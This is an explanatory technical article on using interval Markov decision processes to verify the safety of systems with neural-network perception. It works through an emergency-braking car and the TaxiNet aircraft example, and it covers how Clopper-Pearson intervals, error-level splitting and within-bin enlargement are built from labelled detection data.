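# Interval Markov Decision Processes as Conservative Models of Learned Perception

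## What does it mean to verify a system that sees through a learned component?

Automatic emergency braking stops a car when its driver fails to. A camera takes pictures of the road, a neural network reports whether each picture contains an obstacle, and a controller brakes when the network reports one. Suppose the obstacle is a parked car and the network sometimes misses it. A single miss rarely matters, because the camera takes another picture a fraction of a second later, but enough misses in a row cause a crash. Verifying this system means proving a bound on the probability of a crash, for instance that the car stops in time on at least 98 of every 100 approaches.

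An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) is a mathematical model that represents the network's error rates as ranges instead of single numbers. A model checker, a program that examines everything the model can do, uses those ranges to compute the lowest and highest probability that the car stays safe. The same approach applies to aircraft, robots and other machines that rely on a learned component to perceive their surroundings.

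The braking example is ordinary. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports that the 20 manufacturers in a voluntary US agreement now equip nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds with automatic braking. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator proposed moving the deadline for tougher federal requirements from September 2029 to September 2031 because, according to its administrator, the technology had not advanced as much as expected.

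### The braking loop

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, describe the car with four equations that repeat at every time step t:

- y(t) = g(x(t), w(t)). The sensor turns the true state x(t), here the car's distance and speed, into an observation y(t), here an image. The term w(t) stands for noise.
- z(t) = h(y(t)). The network turns the image into an output z(t), which is 1 for "obstacle detected" and 0 otherwise.
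- u(t) = c(z(t)). The controller turns the output into an action u(t), here an amount of braking.
- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). The physics of the car turns the present state and the action into the next state.

The sensor and the network together form the perception component. The full system is a closed loop because each action changes what the camera photographs next. Braking early, for example, lets the camera take more pictures before the car reaches the danger zone. If the car misses the obstacle, it sooner reaches a distance where the chance of detection may be quite different.

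The braking controller reads distance and speed as well as the detector's output, so the third equation is more exactly u(t) = c(x(t), z(t)). It can apply no braking, light braking or full braking. It never brakes without a detection. When the detector reports one, the controller checks two quantities against fixed thresholds: the time to collision at the present speed, and a warning index that compares the remaining distance with the distance the car needs to stop. It brakes fully if both have fallen to their thresholds, lightly if only one has, and not at all if neither has.

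For example, a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. To stay more than 5 m from the obstacle, it must begin full braking more than 30 m away. If it starts 50 m away, it therefore has one second to detect the obstacle. Later misses also matter, because this controller releases the brakes in any step without a detection.

### Why the camera and the network resist modelling

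Of the four functions, the controller c and the dynamics f are easy to write down, because engineers wrote the controller and the dynamics come from mechanics. The sensor g and the network h are harder to model. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) study an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways by camera. They name three obstacles: the network may have millions of parameters, the camera is complicated too, and the environment is the world at large. One position on the taxiway corresponds to many images, depending on light, weather and temporary sensor faults. A model from first principles would have to generate all of those images with the right frequencies and then follow each one through the network. Researchers have proved closed-loop safety for systems whose sensors return a few numbers, but those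 proofs become intractable when the input is an image.

It is also hard to specify what the network should do. A requirement like "keep a safe distance" is easy to formalize, but Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) point out in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* that nobody can practically specify which arrangements of pixels make up a given handwritten digit, let alone a pedestrian on a city street. Without a definition of a correct detection, we cannot prove the network correct.

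The remaining option is to treat the perception component as a black box and measure how its outputs relate to its inputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table that gives, for each true position of the aircraft, the probability of each position the network might report. They estimate these probabilities by running the network on labelled images and counting how often it reports each position for each true one.

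### Why accuracy is not a crash probability

A good accuracy score doesn't show that a system is safe, because safety also depends on where the detector's errors occur. For example, two detectors could both be 90% accurate on test images spread evenly over distances from 0 to 200 m. One misses one image in ten at every distance, while the other misses every image between 30 and 50 m and no others. In the car that starts 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the first detector will almost certainly report the obstacle while there is still room to stop. With the second, the car starts braking too late every time and ends up less than 5 m from the obstacle.

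Standard scores hide this kind of difference. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, note that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 m straight ahead. They scored each error by how much braking or steering it would require, and 65% to 93% of errors on two public driving datasets fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. Badithela and colleagues point out that the ordinary error count is too harsh if a car would stop for a group of pedestrians whether its detector found one of them or all of them.

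Accuracy scores are still useful for choosing between detectors. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that common detection scores correlate strongly with how well a car drives in a closed loop, and more strongly than scores designed around the car's planning software. But a manufacturer cannot determine from this correlation whether the better detector leads to a crash on one approach in ten or one in ten thousand. That requires a model of the whole loop that includes the detector's error rates.

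### From Markov chains to intervals

The simplest such model is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state has fixed probabilities for which state comes next, and these add up to 1. Labels mark the states of interest, such as those in which the car is too close.

To keep the chain small enough to work out by hand, suppose that the network reports once every 0.6 seconds, during which the car travels 12 m, and that a single detection makes the car brake fully until it stops. The car starts 48 m from the obstacle. If the network misses the obstacle there, it can still detect it in time at 36 m, but at 24 m the car is too close to stop in time. Suppose the network detects the obstacle with probability 0.8 at 48 m and 0.9 at 36 m. The car fails to stop in time only if the network misses twice, which has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

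The car must always stay more than 5 m from the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues write this requirement as □(d > L), where □ means "always", d is the distance to the obstacle and L is 5 m. It is a safety property, meaning that any violation occurs within a finite time. The safety probability is the chance that a run of the system satisfies the property. In the small chain, it is 0.98.

Real distances are continuous, though, and a finite model has to divide them into bins. If each bin is 10 m wide, the model records only that the car starts between 40 and 50 m away. After a miss and 12 m of travel, the car could be 28 to 38 m away, so it may be in the 30–40 m bin, where it gets its second chance, or in the 20–30 m bin, where it is too late. These two cases have no sensible probabilities, because which one occurs depends on the car's exact starting position, which the model does not record.

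A Markov decision process (MDP) allows for this by offering one or more actions in each state, each with its own fixed probabilities for the next state. A Markov chain is an MDP with one action per state. A scheduler is the rule that picks the actions. In the braking model, one scheduler always sends the car to the 30–40 m bin after a miss, and the safety probability is again 0.98. Another always sends it to the 20–30 m bin, and the safety probability drops to 0.80. These are the property's maximum and minimum probabilities over all schedulers.

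An IMDP adds uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Each transition has a lower and an upper bound, and the true probability may lie anywhere between them as long as the probabilities leaving a state add up to 1. Suppose we can conclude from labelled data only that the network detects the obstacle with probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in the 40–50 m bin, and between 0.85 and 0.95 in the 30–40 m bin. An imagined opponent, called the adversary, picks the worst values in these intervals. If the scheduler skips the second chance, the adversary picks 0.7, and the minimum safety probability falls to 0.70. For the maximum, every choice favours the car, which gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995.

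| Model of the same car | Minimum safety probability | Maximum safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, exact positions | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| MDP, 10 m bins | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| IMDP, 10 m bins and intervals | 0.70 | 0.995 |

The adversary's freedom depends partly on convention. In *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha distinguish two readings of a Markov chain with interval probabilities. In one, the adversary fixes all the probabilities at the start. In the other, which they call the IMDP reading, it chooses again before every transition, so a car that stays in one bin for five images could face a different detection rate at each. The readings can give different answers to questions that combine several probabilities. According to the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), they agree on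 how likely a model is to reach a bad state.

Terminology varies in this literature. Suilen and colleagues use "policy", "scheduler" and "strategy" as synonyms and call the adversary "nature". The scheduler's role also varies, and this difference matters more. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that designs controllers, so the designer chooses the strategy. The strategy picks actions to maximize the probability of success, while the adversary picks transition probabilities to minimize it. In the braking problem, the controller already exists and the designer has nothing left to choose. The scheduler represents only what the bins leave out, and a cautious analysis must assume that it also minimizes the probability of success. The minimum is therefore taken over schedulers and adversaries together.

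### Erring on the safe side

The IMDP in the table has a minimum of 0.70 for a car whose true safety probability is 0.98. That is a poor estimate, but it is wrong in the harmless direction. A model that contains every behaviour of the real system, and perhaps some that the real system never shows, is a conservative abstraction. Its worst case is at least as bad as reality. Cleaveland and colleagues put the aim as an inequality:

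P_min(model satisfies ψ) ≤ P(real system satisfies ψ)

Here ψ is the safety property. If a regulator required a safety probability of 0.95, a car that meets the requirement would fail under the 10 m model, and the manufacturer would have to do more work. Under a model that violated the inequality, a car could pass without meeting the requirement. A useful model also needs tightness, meaning bounds close to the true value, because a model with a minimum safety probability of zero satisfies the inequality for any car.

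Cleaveland and colleagues split the model into two parts so that each can use the knowledge available for it. The controller-and-dynamics part lists, for each bin and each perception output, every bin the car could reach next. It assigns no probabilities to these bins, and the scheduler picks among them. This part is conservative if, wherever in the bin the car really is, its true next position falls in one of the listed bins. Engineers know how to build such lists from the equations of motion. The perception part contains the intervals, which come from data. It is conservative if each bin's interval covers the true detection probability at every point in the bin.

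Parallel composition joins the two parts into one model, whose states are pairs with one state from each part. When the parts share an action, they move together and their probabilities multiply. Otherwise, only the part that has the action moves. The shared actions here are the perception outputs. In the 40–50 m bin, "no detection" has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 in the perception part. On that output, the controller-and-dynamics part moves with probability 1 to whichever bin the scheduler picks, so the joint model makes that move with probability between 0.1 and 0.3.

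Once the controller and dynamics have been modeled, the remaining difficulty is perception, which Cleaveland and colleagues treat as a separate problem. The inputs are a conservative model of the controller and dynamics, a safety property, and a list of pairs, each giving a true state of the system and what the black box reported in that state. The task is to build a perception model from those pairs such that the composed model satisfies the inequality. Because an unlucky sample can be misleading, they require this with high probability over the data, which is different from a high probability that the car is safe. In earlier work on building perception models from data, Badithela and colleagues measured detection rates separately for each range of distance, and Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for their taxiing aircraft. In Cleaveland and colleagues' view, neither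 group could show that its model was conservative, because neither allowed for a detection rate that varies within a bin.

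## Why is a single measured error rate for each situation not enough?

The first models built from a network's measured errors were Markov chains in which each error probability was a single measured frequency rather than an interval. These point-estimate models are quick to build and check, but the model checker treats the frequencies as exact even though they come from a limited number of images.

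### From error counts to a Markov chain

Engineers routinely evaluate a classifier by computing a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true class, how often the network reported each class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to turn this table into a Markov chain of the whole system. The algorithm goes through every state of the car and every report the network might make. For each pair, it looks up what the controller would do, finds the state the car would move to, and adds the frequency of that report to the probability of that move.

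In their example, a car must stop in cell 56 of a road if a pedestrian is waiting beside cell 57. In an illustrative matrix, the network reports a pedestrian correctly 10 times in 15, as some other object 2 times in 15, and as an empty sidewalk 3 times in 15. A car that starts at speed 10 and loses at most one unit of speed per step has to slow down at all ten steps to stop in time. The controller slows down for objects as well as pedestrians, so either report will do for the first nine steps, but the last step requires the correct one. The car therefore stops with probability (12/15)⁹ × (10/15), or about 0.09. (The paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point one place off.)

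In their 2023 paper, Badithela and colleagues ran the YOLOv3 detector on street scenes from the nuScenes dataset and made a separate confusion matrix for each 10 m band of distance. Within 10 m, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians. This result is poor partly because the detector used a single camera and was trained on a different dataset, and because the analysis ignored tracking from one image to the next. At low speeds, the calculated probability of meeting the safety requirement was about twice as high with the separate matrices as with a single matrix for all distances, although the two calculations differed only in how the images were grouped.

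In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) used confusion matrices to design controllers. Their method, DeepDECS, also runs checks on the network while the system operates, such as whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8. It makes one matrix for inputs that pass a check and another for inputs that fail. They tested it on a simulated robot whose network predicts whether the robot is about to collide with another moving machine. When no collision was coming, the network was right on 95% of the test samples that passed the confidence check and on only 50% of those that failed it. A controller that receives the result of the check can therefore rely more on predictions that pass and act more cautiously on those that fail.

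DeepDECS treats each measured frequency as the true probability. It justifies this with the law of large numbers, which guarantees that the two match only as the number of samples approaches infinity. The robot's matrices came from 49,000 samples, so most of their entries are probably close to the truth, but the method doesn't calculate how close. It models the chance that the network misjudges the next input, but not the uncertainty about how large that chance is. Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic, and only the second shrinks with more data.

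### The taxiing aircraft

The Boeing taxiing system uses a network called TaxiNet, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the center line and how many degrees its heading is off. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the center line and within 35 degrees of straight ahead. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the positions into five classes and the headings into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. These are the counts for heading:

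| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities for the model. For example, when the aircraft is heading straight, the network outputs "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. A second matrix gives the probabilities for position in the same way. The two matrices, combined with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion, form a Markov chain.

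Păsăreanu and colleagues used a model checker called PRISM to compute two probabilities for this chain, each specified by a query in a logic for probabilities over time. The first query is P=?[F(he = −1)], where "he" is the heading error, −1 marks a heading beyond 35 degrees, F means "eventually" and P=? stands for the probability to be computed. The second query has the same form but is for leaving the taxiway.

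They also tested the system with a run-time guard, a set of rules that use the activity of the network's neurons to flag images it is likely to misclassify. When the rules flag an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten flagged images in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed. The network classified the heading correctly in 76% of these, compared with 70% of all the images.

The paper plots its results without printing the numbers, but the model is small enough to multiply out by hand. Over three moves, starting on the center line and heading straight, the probabilities are:

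| Failure within three moves | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | about 0.9% | about 0.4% |
| Heading exceeds 35 degrees | about 1.7% | about 0.8% |

Most heading failures in the model require two mistakes. First, the network classifies a straight-heading aircraft as heading left, so the controller turns it right. Then the network classifies the right-heading aircraft as heading left, and the controller turns it right again, past the limit. The guard helps mainly with the second mistake, reducing it from 10.7% to 4.8% of right-heading images.

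### An error that never appeared in the data

The same failure could happen on the other side, where an aircraft already heading left turns left again because the network reports that it is heading right. The network made this mistake on none of the 2,101 left-heading images in the data, so the model gives the mistake a probability of exactly 0.

Even if a network makes no errors in a test, its true error rate could easily be above zero. If the network makes an error with probability p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.0014 and n = 2,101, this is about 5%, so a network that makes the mistake on 0.14% of images would still show no errors in about 5% of tests this size. At the usual 95% confidence level, the data only rule out rates above roughly 0.14%.

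When an aircraft is left of the center line and heading left, the chance that its next move takes it past the heading limit is below 0.01% in the published model. The higher error rate of 0.14% would raise that chance to about 0.09%. The probability of a heading failure over all three moves would barely change, though, because most failures occur on the right, where the network is much less accurate.

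In other systems, an error in the measured rate matters more. In the small braking example, the car fails to stop in time only if the network misses the obstacle at 48 m and again at 36 m. Suppose the network detected the obstacle in all 300 test images taken at 36 m. A point-estimate model would then put the probability of failure at 0.2 × 0 = 0. But 300 images without a miss are also compatible with a miss rate of about 1%, which would make the failure probability 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or one approach in 500. If a regulator allowed one failure in 1,000 approaches, the car would pass under the point-estimate model, even though 300 images are too few to show that it meets the requirement.

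Measured rates of zero also become more common as a system improves. Without the guard, TaxiNet misclassified 4 of 2,693 images taken just left of the center line as being to the right of it, a rate of 0.15%. The guard rejected all four, leaving no such errors among the 2,168 images that passed its check, so the guarded model gives this error a probability of zero. The guard may well have made the error rarer, but the remaining images are still compatible with a rate of about 0.14%, almost the same as before.

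### A confidence interval on the final answer

Păsăreanu and colleagues knew that their frequencies could be off, and they tried to calculate by how much. Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016) had introduced FACT, a model checker for Markov chains whose probabilities are unknown but for which counts are available. It computes a confidence interval for the answer to the safety question, rather than a single number.

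*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The tool first calculates a confidence interval for each unknown probability from the counts. It then works out a formula for the answer in terms of those probabilities. Finally, it finds the formula's lowest and highest values within the intervals. For the small braking example, the probability of failing to stop in time is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates at 48 m and 36 m. If p₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and p₂ between 0.85 and 0.95, the probability of failure lies between 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045.

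An interval like this can be too wide to show whether a system meets its requirement. Alasmari and colleagues give the example of a web server that must handle at least 92% of requests successfully. If the interval runs from 76% to 98%, the server might or might not meet the requirement, and the engineers need more data. A point estimate would hide this uncertainty, because a single number is either high enough or too low.

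For TaxiNet, FACT produced intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and they were narrower with the guard than without it. But the formulas grow quickly with the number of steps. PRISM checked 30 steps of the guarded point-estimate model in less than a tenth of a second, while FACT could not go beyond four steps (three aircraft moves) within two hours.

To get that far, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to remove every error that never appeared in the data. They note that, strictly, each of these errors should have its own unknown probability, with a count of zero. When they included them, the heading question took 141 seconds instead of 6 at a setting of three steps, and FACT gave no result for four steps or for the other questions. So the published intervals allow for uncertainty only about the errors that TaxiNet made in the data. This undercuts the purpose of the method, because Alasmari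 and colleagues say the reason to use confidence intervals instead of point estimates is that rare events may be missing from the counts.

Păsăreanu and colleagues defend the shortcut by pointing out that removing the zeros hardly changed the interval in the one case where they could compare. That fits the hand calculation above, in which the errors on the right dominate. But it would not hold for the braking car with 300 perfect images, where removing the zero fixes p₂ at 1 and shrinks the confidence interval for failure to exactly 0.

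### Which gaps intervals can close

Intervals are designed to account for sampling error, the difference between a measured frequency and the true rate that arises because the data set is finite. This error can be noticeable even when the counts are large. TaxiNet classified 211 of 1,972 right-heading images as left-heading, which is 10.7%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 9.4% to 12.1%. Varying this one rate over its interval moves the probability of a heading failure between about 1.5% and 1.9%. A zero count also gets an interval, which runs from 0 to a positive upper limit. The Clopper-Pearson interval, for example, works for both zero and nonzero counts.

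Variation inside a bin is harder to handle, and collecting more data does not remove it. Suppose a detector finds the obstacle 95% of the time at 30 m and 75% of the time at 40 m, with a steady decline in between. If the test images are spread evenly over the bin, the measured rate will be about 85%. The 95% interval is roughly 76% to 91% with 100 images, and 84.3% to 85.7% with 10,000. Only the wider interval contains the 79% detection rate at 38 m. The larger data set gives a more precise estimate of the average over the bin, but a car is at one particular distance. TaxiNet's bins are also coarse, with only three classes for 70 degrees of heading. An interval can cover this variation only if someone widens it enough, a step called enlargement, which requires some knowledge of how quickly the rate changes inside the bin.

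The intervals do not account for changed conditions, because their width depends only on the data used to compute them. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images the aircraft sees in operation come from the same fixed distribution as the test images. Calinescu and colleagues make a similar assumption for DeepDECS and give the example of an outdoor vision system that is trained in summer and then has to work in snow. A million summer images would make the intervals very narrow but no more accurate for winter. Later work by some of the same researchers addresses changed conditions with methods separate from the intervals. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate table of error rates for each environmental condition, and *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS with a monitor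 that updates the network and the controller when it detects changes in the inputs.

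## How are probability intervals built from labelled perception data?

Cleaveland and colleagues build the perception part of their model from N pairs, each containing a true state of the car and the network's report in that state. They divide the state space into bins, compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin, and then widen each interval to allow for changes in the rate within the bin.

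To check their method against known detection rates, they replace the network with a simulated detector. It detects an obstacle x metres away with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1(x − 35)))

This probability falls from 0.97 at 0 m to 0.50 at 35 m and 0.18 at 50 m. The worked example uses the bin from 30 to 40 m, where the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.38. Suppose the detector found the obstacle in 100 of 200 trials in this bin, and the model has 10 bins.

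### Dividing the state space

The simplest bins all have the same width. Cleaveland and colleagues also describe bins that each hold the same number of data points, made by sorting the N pairs by distance and cutting the list into b pieces of N/b pairs each. Equal-width bins can end up with very few images, and equal-count bins are wide wherever images are scarce. In their experiments, the choice between the two made little or no difference.

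Engineers who can decide where to collect data can use regions of equal width with the same number of samples in each. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* for the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's range of positions and velocities into 1,008 rectangular tiles, placed the car in each tile and collected 100 position estimates from a vision network for each tile.

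The number of bins grows quickly when detection depends on several quantities. Ten bins each for distance, speed and viewing angle make 1,000 bins, and the data must cover them all. The perception bins don't have to match the bins of the controller-and-dynamics part, though. If a bin in that part runs from 28 to 32 m, it overlaps the perception bins on both sides of 30 m, and the scheduler chooses which of the two intervals applies. An engineer can therefore track the car's motion in fine steps and still keep the perception bins wide enough to contain plenty of images.

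### An interval for each bin

Let n be the number of images in a bin and k the number in which the network detected the obstacle. The measured rate is k/n. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with this count, where an error level α determines what counts as reasonable. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the upper limit U as the rate at which k or fewer detections would have a probability of exactly α/2. The lower limit L is the rate at which k or more detections would have that probability:

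Pr(Bin(n, U) ≤ k) = α/2

Pr(Bin(n, L) ≥ k) = α/2

Here Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. A count of k or fewer would be very unlikely if the true rate were above U, and a count of k or more would be very unlikely if it were below L.

Software usually computes the limits from the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, give the formulas:

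L = BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

U = BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

BetaInv(q; a, b) is the value that a Beta(a, b) variable falls below with probability q. For 100 detections in 200 trials and α = 0.05, the interval is 0.43 to 0.57.

The formula for L fails when k = 0, because both parameters of a Beta distribution must be positive. In that case L is 0, since no rate is too low to produce zero detections. The upper limit still exists, and the condition (1 − U)ⁿ = α/2 gives U = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). When k = n, the limits are U = 1 and L = (α/2)^(1/n). For the 300 perfect images in the previous section, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 0.988 to 1, which allows a miss rate of up to 1.2%. (The earlier figure of 1% puts the whole 5% error on one side.)

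Cleaveland and colleagues chose the Clopper-Pearson interval because its coverage, the probability that it contains the true rate, never falls below the stated level. Other intervals are often narrower but lack this property. Scarbro and Mangal considered the popular Wilson interval and rejected it because its coverage can be too low, especially for rates near 0 or 1, which are the rates that matter for a good detector. Suppose a network misses 0.058% of obstacles and is tested on 300 images. If it misses one, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate starts at 0.059%, just above the true rate, and with more misses it starts higher. The test has at least one miss about 16% of the time, so the Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 84% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains it about 99% of the time.

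Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler interval that also has guaranteed coverage, k/n ± √(ln(2/α)/(2n)). But *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside it. The difference is largest for rates near 0 or 1, because Hoeffding's margin does not depend on k. With 300 detections in 300 images, the Hoeffding interval allows a miss rate of up to 7.8%, compared with 1.2% for Clopper-Pearson.

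### Dividing the error level among the bins

The model checker uses every bin's interval, so one wrong interval could make the final answer wrong. If ten bins each have a 95% interval and their data are independent, the chance that all ten intervals are correct could be as low as 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

To prevent this, Cleaveland and colleagues start from the error level they want for the whole model, α_MC, and work backwards. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. If there are |S| bins and each interval is wrong with probability at most α, this sum is |S| × α. It equals α_MC if

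α = α_MC / |S|

Splitting an overall error level of 0.05 equally across 10 bins gives each bin α = 0.005, or a 99.5% interval. For 100 detections in 200 trials, this interval runs from 0.399 to 0.601, or about ±0.10, compared with about ±0.07 for a 95% interval.

The union bound holds whether or not the errors in different bins are independent. Scarbro and Mangal note that independent errors would allow a larger α for each interval, but with ten bins it would only rise from 0.005 to 1 − 0.95^(1/10) = 0.0051. It is more useful to divide α_MC unequally among the bins, which the proof allows as long as the shares add up to no more than α_MC. An engineer could give a larger share to the distances at which a miss is most dangerous, provided the shares are fixed before anyone looks at the data.

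### Allowing for change inside a bin

A confidence interval covers only the average rate in a bin, however many images there are. A detector with a constant rate of 0.5 would produce the same kind of count as the one in the example, so k and n don't show how much the rate varies across the bin.

In the example, the interval from 0.399 to 0.601 contains the average but not the rates near the ends of the bin. At 40 m the true rate is 0.378, so a model with this interval would be too optimistic about a car at that distance.

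Cleaveland and colleagues therefore estimate how much the rate changes across each bin. They fit a logistic regression to the whole data set. This surrogate model has the form

LR(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·x)))

where the fitting procedure chooses the numbers a and b. The enlargement for bin s is the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that bin:

δₛ = max LR(x) − min LR(x), over all x in s

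The final interval is [L − δₛ, U + δₛ]. When distance is the only input, the curve either always rises or always falls, so its highest and lowest values in a bin are at the two ends. If the fit recovers the true curve in the example, then LR(30) = 0.622 and LR(40) = 0.378, which gives δₛ = 0.245. The final interval is then [0.399 − 0.245, 0.601 + 0.245] = [0.154, 0.846].

| Detection rate between 30 and 40 m | Lowest | Highest |
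|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 95% interval for this bin alone | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 99.5% interval, for 10 bins together | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After enlargement | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The final interval contains every true rate in the bin, but it is almost three times as wide as it needs to be, partly because the method adds the full difference δₛ on both sides. Adding half of δₛ would have been enough here, because the average lies midway between the extremes. The interval would then run from 0.28 to 0.72. But the average is not always in the middle. If almost all the test images had come from near 40 m, the measured rate would be close to 0.38, and the rate at 30 m would be almost the full 0.245 higher. Adding the full δₛ on both sides is safe wherever in the bin the images come from. Narrower bins need less enlargement, but each contains fewer images.

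### Why not use the regression's own confidence band?

Cleaveland and colleagues tried replacing the bins' counts with the fitted curve and its confidence band, but the band did not contain the true rates as often as it should. A confidence band is a range around the fitted curve that shows how uncertain its parameters a and b are. It assumes that the true rates follow some logistic curve, so it does not account for the possibility of a different shape.

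Suppose a detector finds 60% of obstacles at short range, 90% at medium range and 60% at long range, perhaps because a very close obstacle doesn't fit in the image. A logistic curve in distance cannot rise and then fall. With 10,000 images at each range, the best fit is a flat line at 70%, with a 95% band from about 69% to 71%. The band is narrow because the sample is large, but it contains none of the three true rates. Separate Clopper-Pearson intervals for the three ranges would be about 59–61%, 89–91% and 59–61%.

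The enlargement uses the same curve, but only to estimate how much the rate changes across a bin; the bin's own counts determine the level. A curve that is too high by the same amount everywhere therefore does not affect the enlargement, but one that is too flat makes it too small. The flat line in this example would add almost nothing to the intervals, even if the true rate changed a lot inside a bin. This is why the guarantee that Cleaveland and colleagues prove assumes that the curve changes across each bin by at least as much as the true rate does.

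### More than two outputs

Many networks choose among more than two outputs. TaxiNet, for example, reports the aircraft's heading as straight, left or right. Cleaveland and colleagues note that their approach can handle any fixed, finite set of outputs, but they give formulas only for two. Scarbro and Mangal, whose method blocks unsafe actions while a system runs, give the general version of the Clopper-Pearson step. For each true state and each output, they count how often the network produced that output in that state and compute an interval from the count. The error levels of all these intervals must add up to no more than the overall error level. If they are equal, each is the overall level divided by the product of the number of states and the number of outputs.

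TaxiNet has three true headings and three outputs, so its heading table needs nine intervals. With an overall error level of 0.05, each gets 0.05/9 = 0.0056. These are the intervals for two of the three headings, calculated from the published counts:

| True heading | Reported heading | Count | Measured rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 744 of 1,972 | 37.7% | 34.7–40.8% |
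| Right | Left | 211 of 1,972 | 10.7% | 8.9–12.8% |
| Right | Right | 1,017 of 1,972 | 51.6% | 48.4–54.7% |
| Left | Straight | 91 of 2,101 | 4.3% | 3.2–5.7% |
| Left | Left | 2,010 of 2,101 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.8% |
| Left | Right | 0 of 2,101 | 0% | 0–0.28% |

The last row is the mistake that the point-estimate model treated as impossible. Here its rate can be as high as 0.28%.

The true rates in each state must add up to 1, which rules out some combinations. For a right-heading aircraft, the three upper limits add up to 108%, so the adversary cannot choose all of them at once. This rule can also narrow a single interval. An output's rate cannot be lower than 1 minus the sum of the other outputs' upper limits, or higher than 1 minus the sum of their lower limits. In Scarbro and Mangal's example, two outputs have intervals of 0.65 to 0.95 and 0.10 to 0.30. The first interval shrinks to 0.70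 to 0.90, because the rate must be at least 1 − 0.30 and at most 1 − 0.10.

When a detector has only two outputs and both Clopper-Pearson intervals come from the same count, the intervals are either both correct or both wrong. For example, if the detection rate is between 0.40 and 0.60, the miss rate is too. Cleaveland and colleagues can therefore divide the error level by the number of bins alone.

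Peper and colleagues also compute one Clopper-Pearson interval per output, but their published algorithm divides the error level only by the number of outputs. The mountain car has 11 outputs, each a range of position errors, so at an overall level of 0.05 each interval has an error level of 0.05/11 ≈ 0.0045. All the intervals in any one tile are then correct with probability at least 95%, but up to 50 of the 1,008 tiles could, on average, contain a wrong interval. To give the same guarantee for the whole model, the algorithm would have to divide by 1,008 × 11 = 11,088, which would make a typical interval about 60% wider.

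The same algorithm creates intervals only for outputs that occurred in a tile. With 100 images per tile, an output that never occurred could still have a true rate of up to 5.9%, even at the weaker error level. Peper and colleagues also omit the enlargement step, so their intervals cover only the average rate in each tile.

Adding the enlargement for several outputs would require a surrogate curve for each output, and a curve's highest value would no longer always be at the edge of a bin. For instance, as an aircraft's true heading moves from left to right, the probability of the output "straight" first rises and then falls, so it may peak inside a bin.

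A network may also report two quantities, as TaxiNet does with position and heading. An engineer can treat each combination as a separate output, which requires many intervals, or build a separate perception part for each quantity. With separate parts, the model checker treats the two as independent and multiplies their intervals, according to PRISM's *Uncertain Models* manual page. This can badly underestimate the chance that both are wrong. If position and heading are each wrong in 8–12% of images, the product is 0.6–1.4%. But if sun glare causes both errors in the same images, both could be wrong in about 10% of images.

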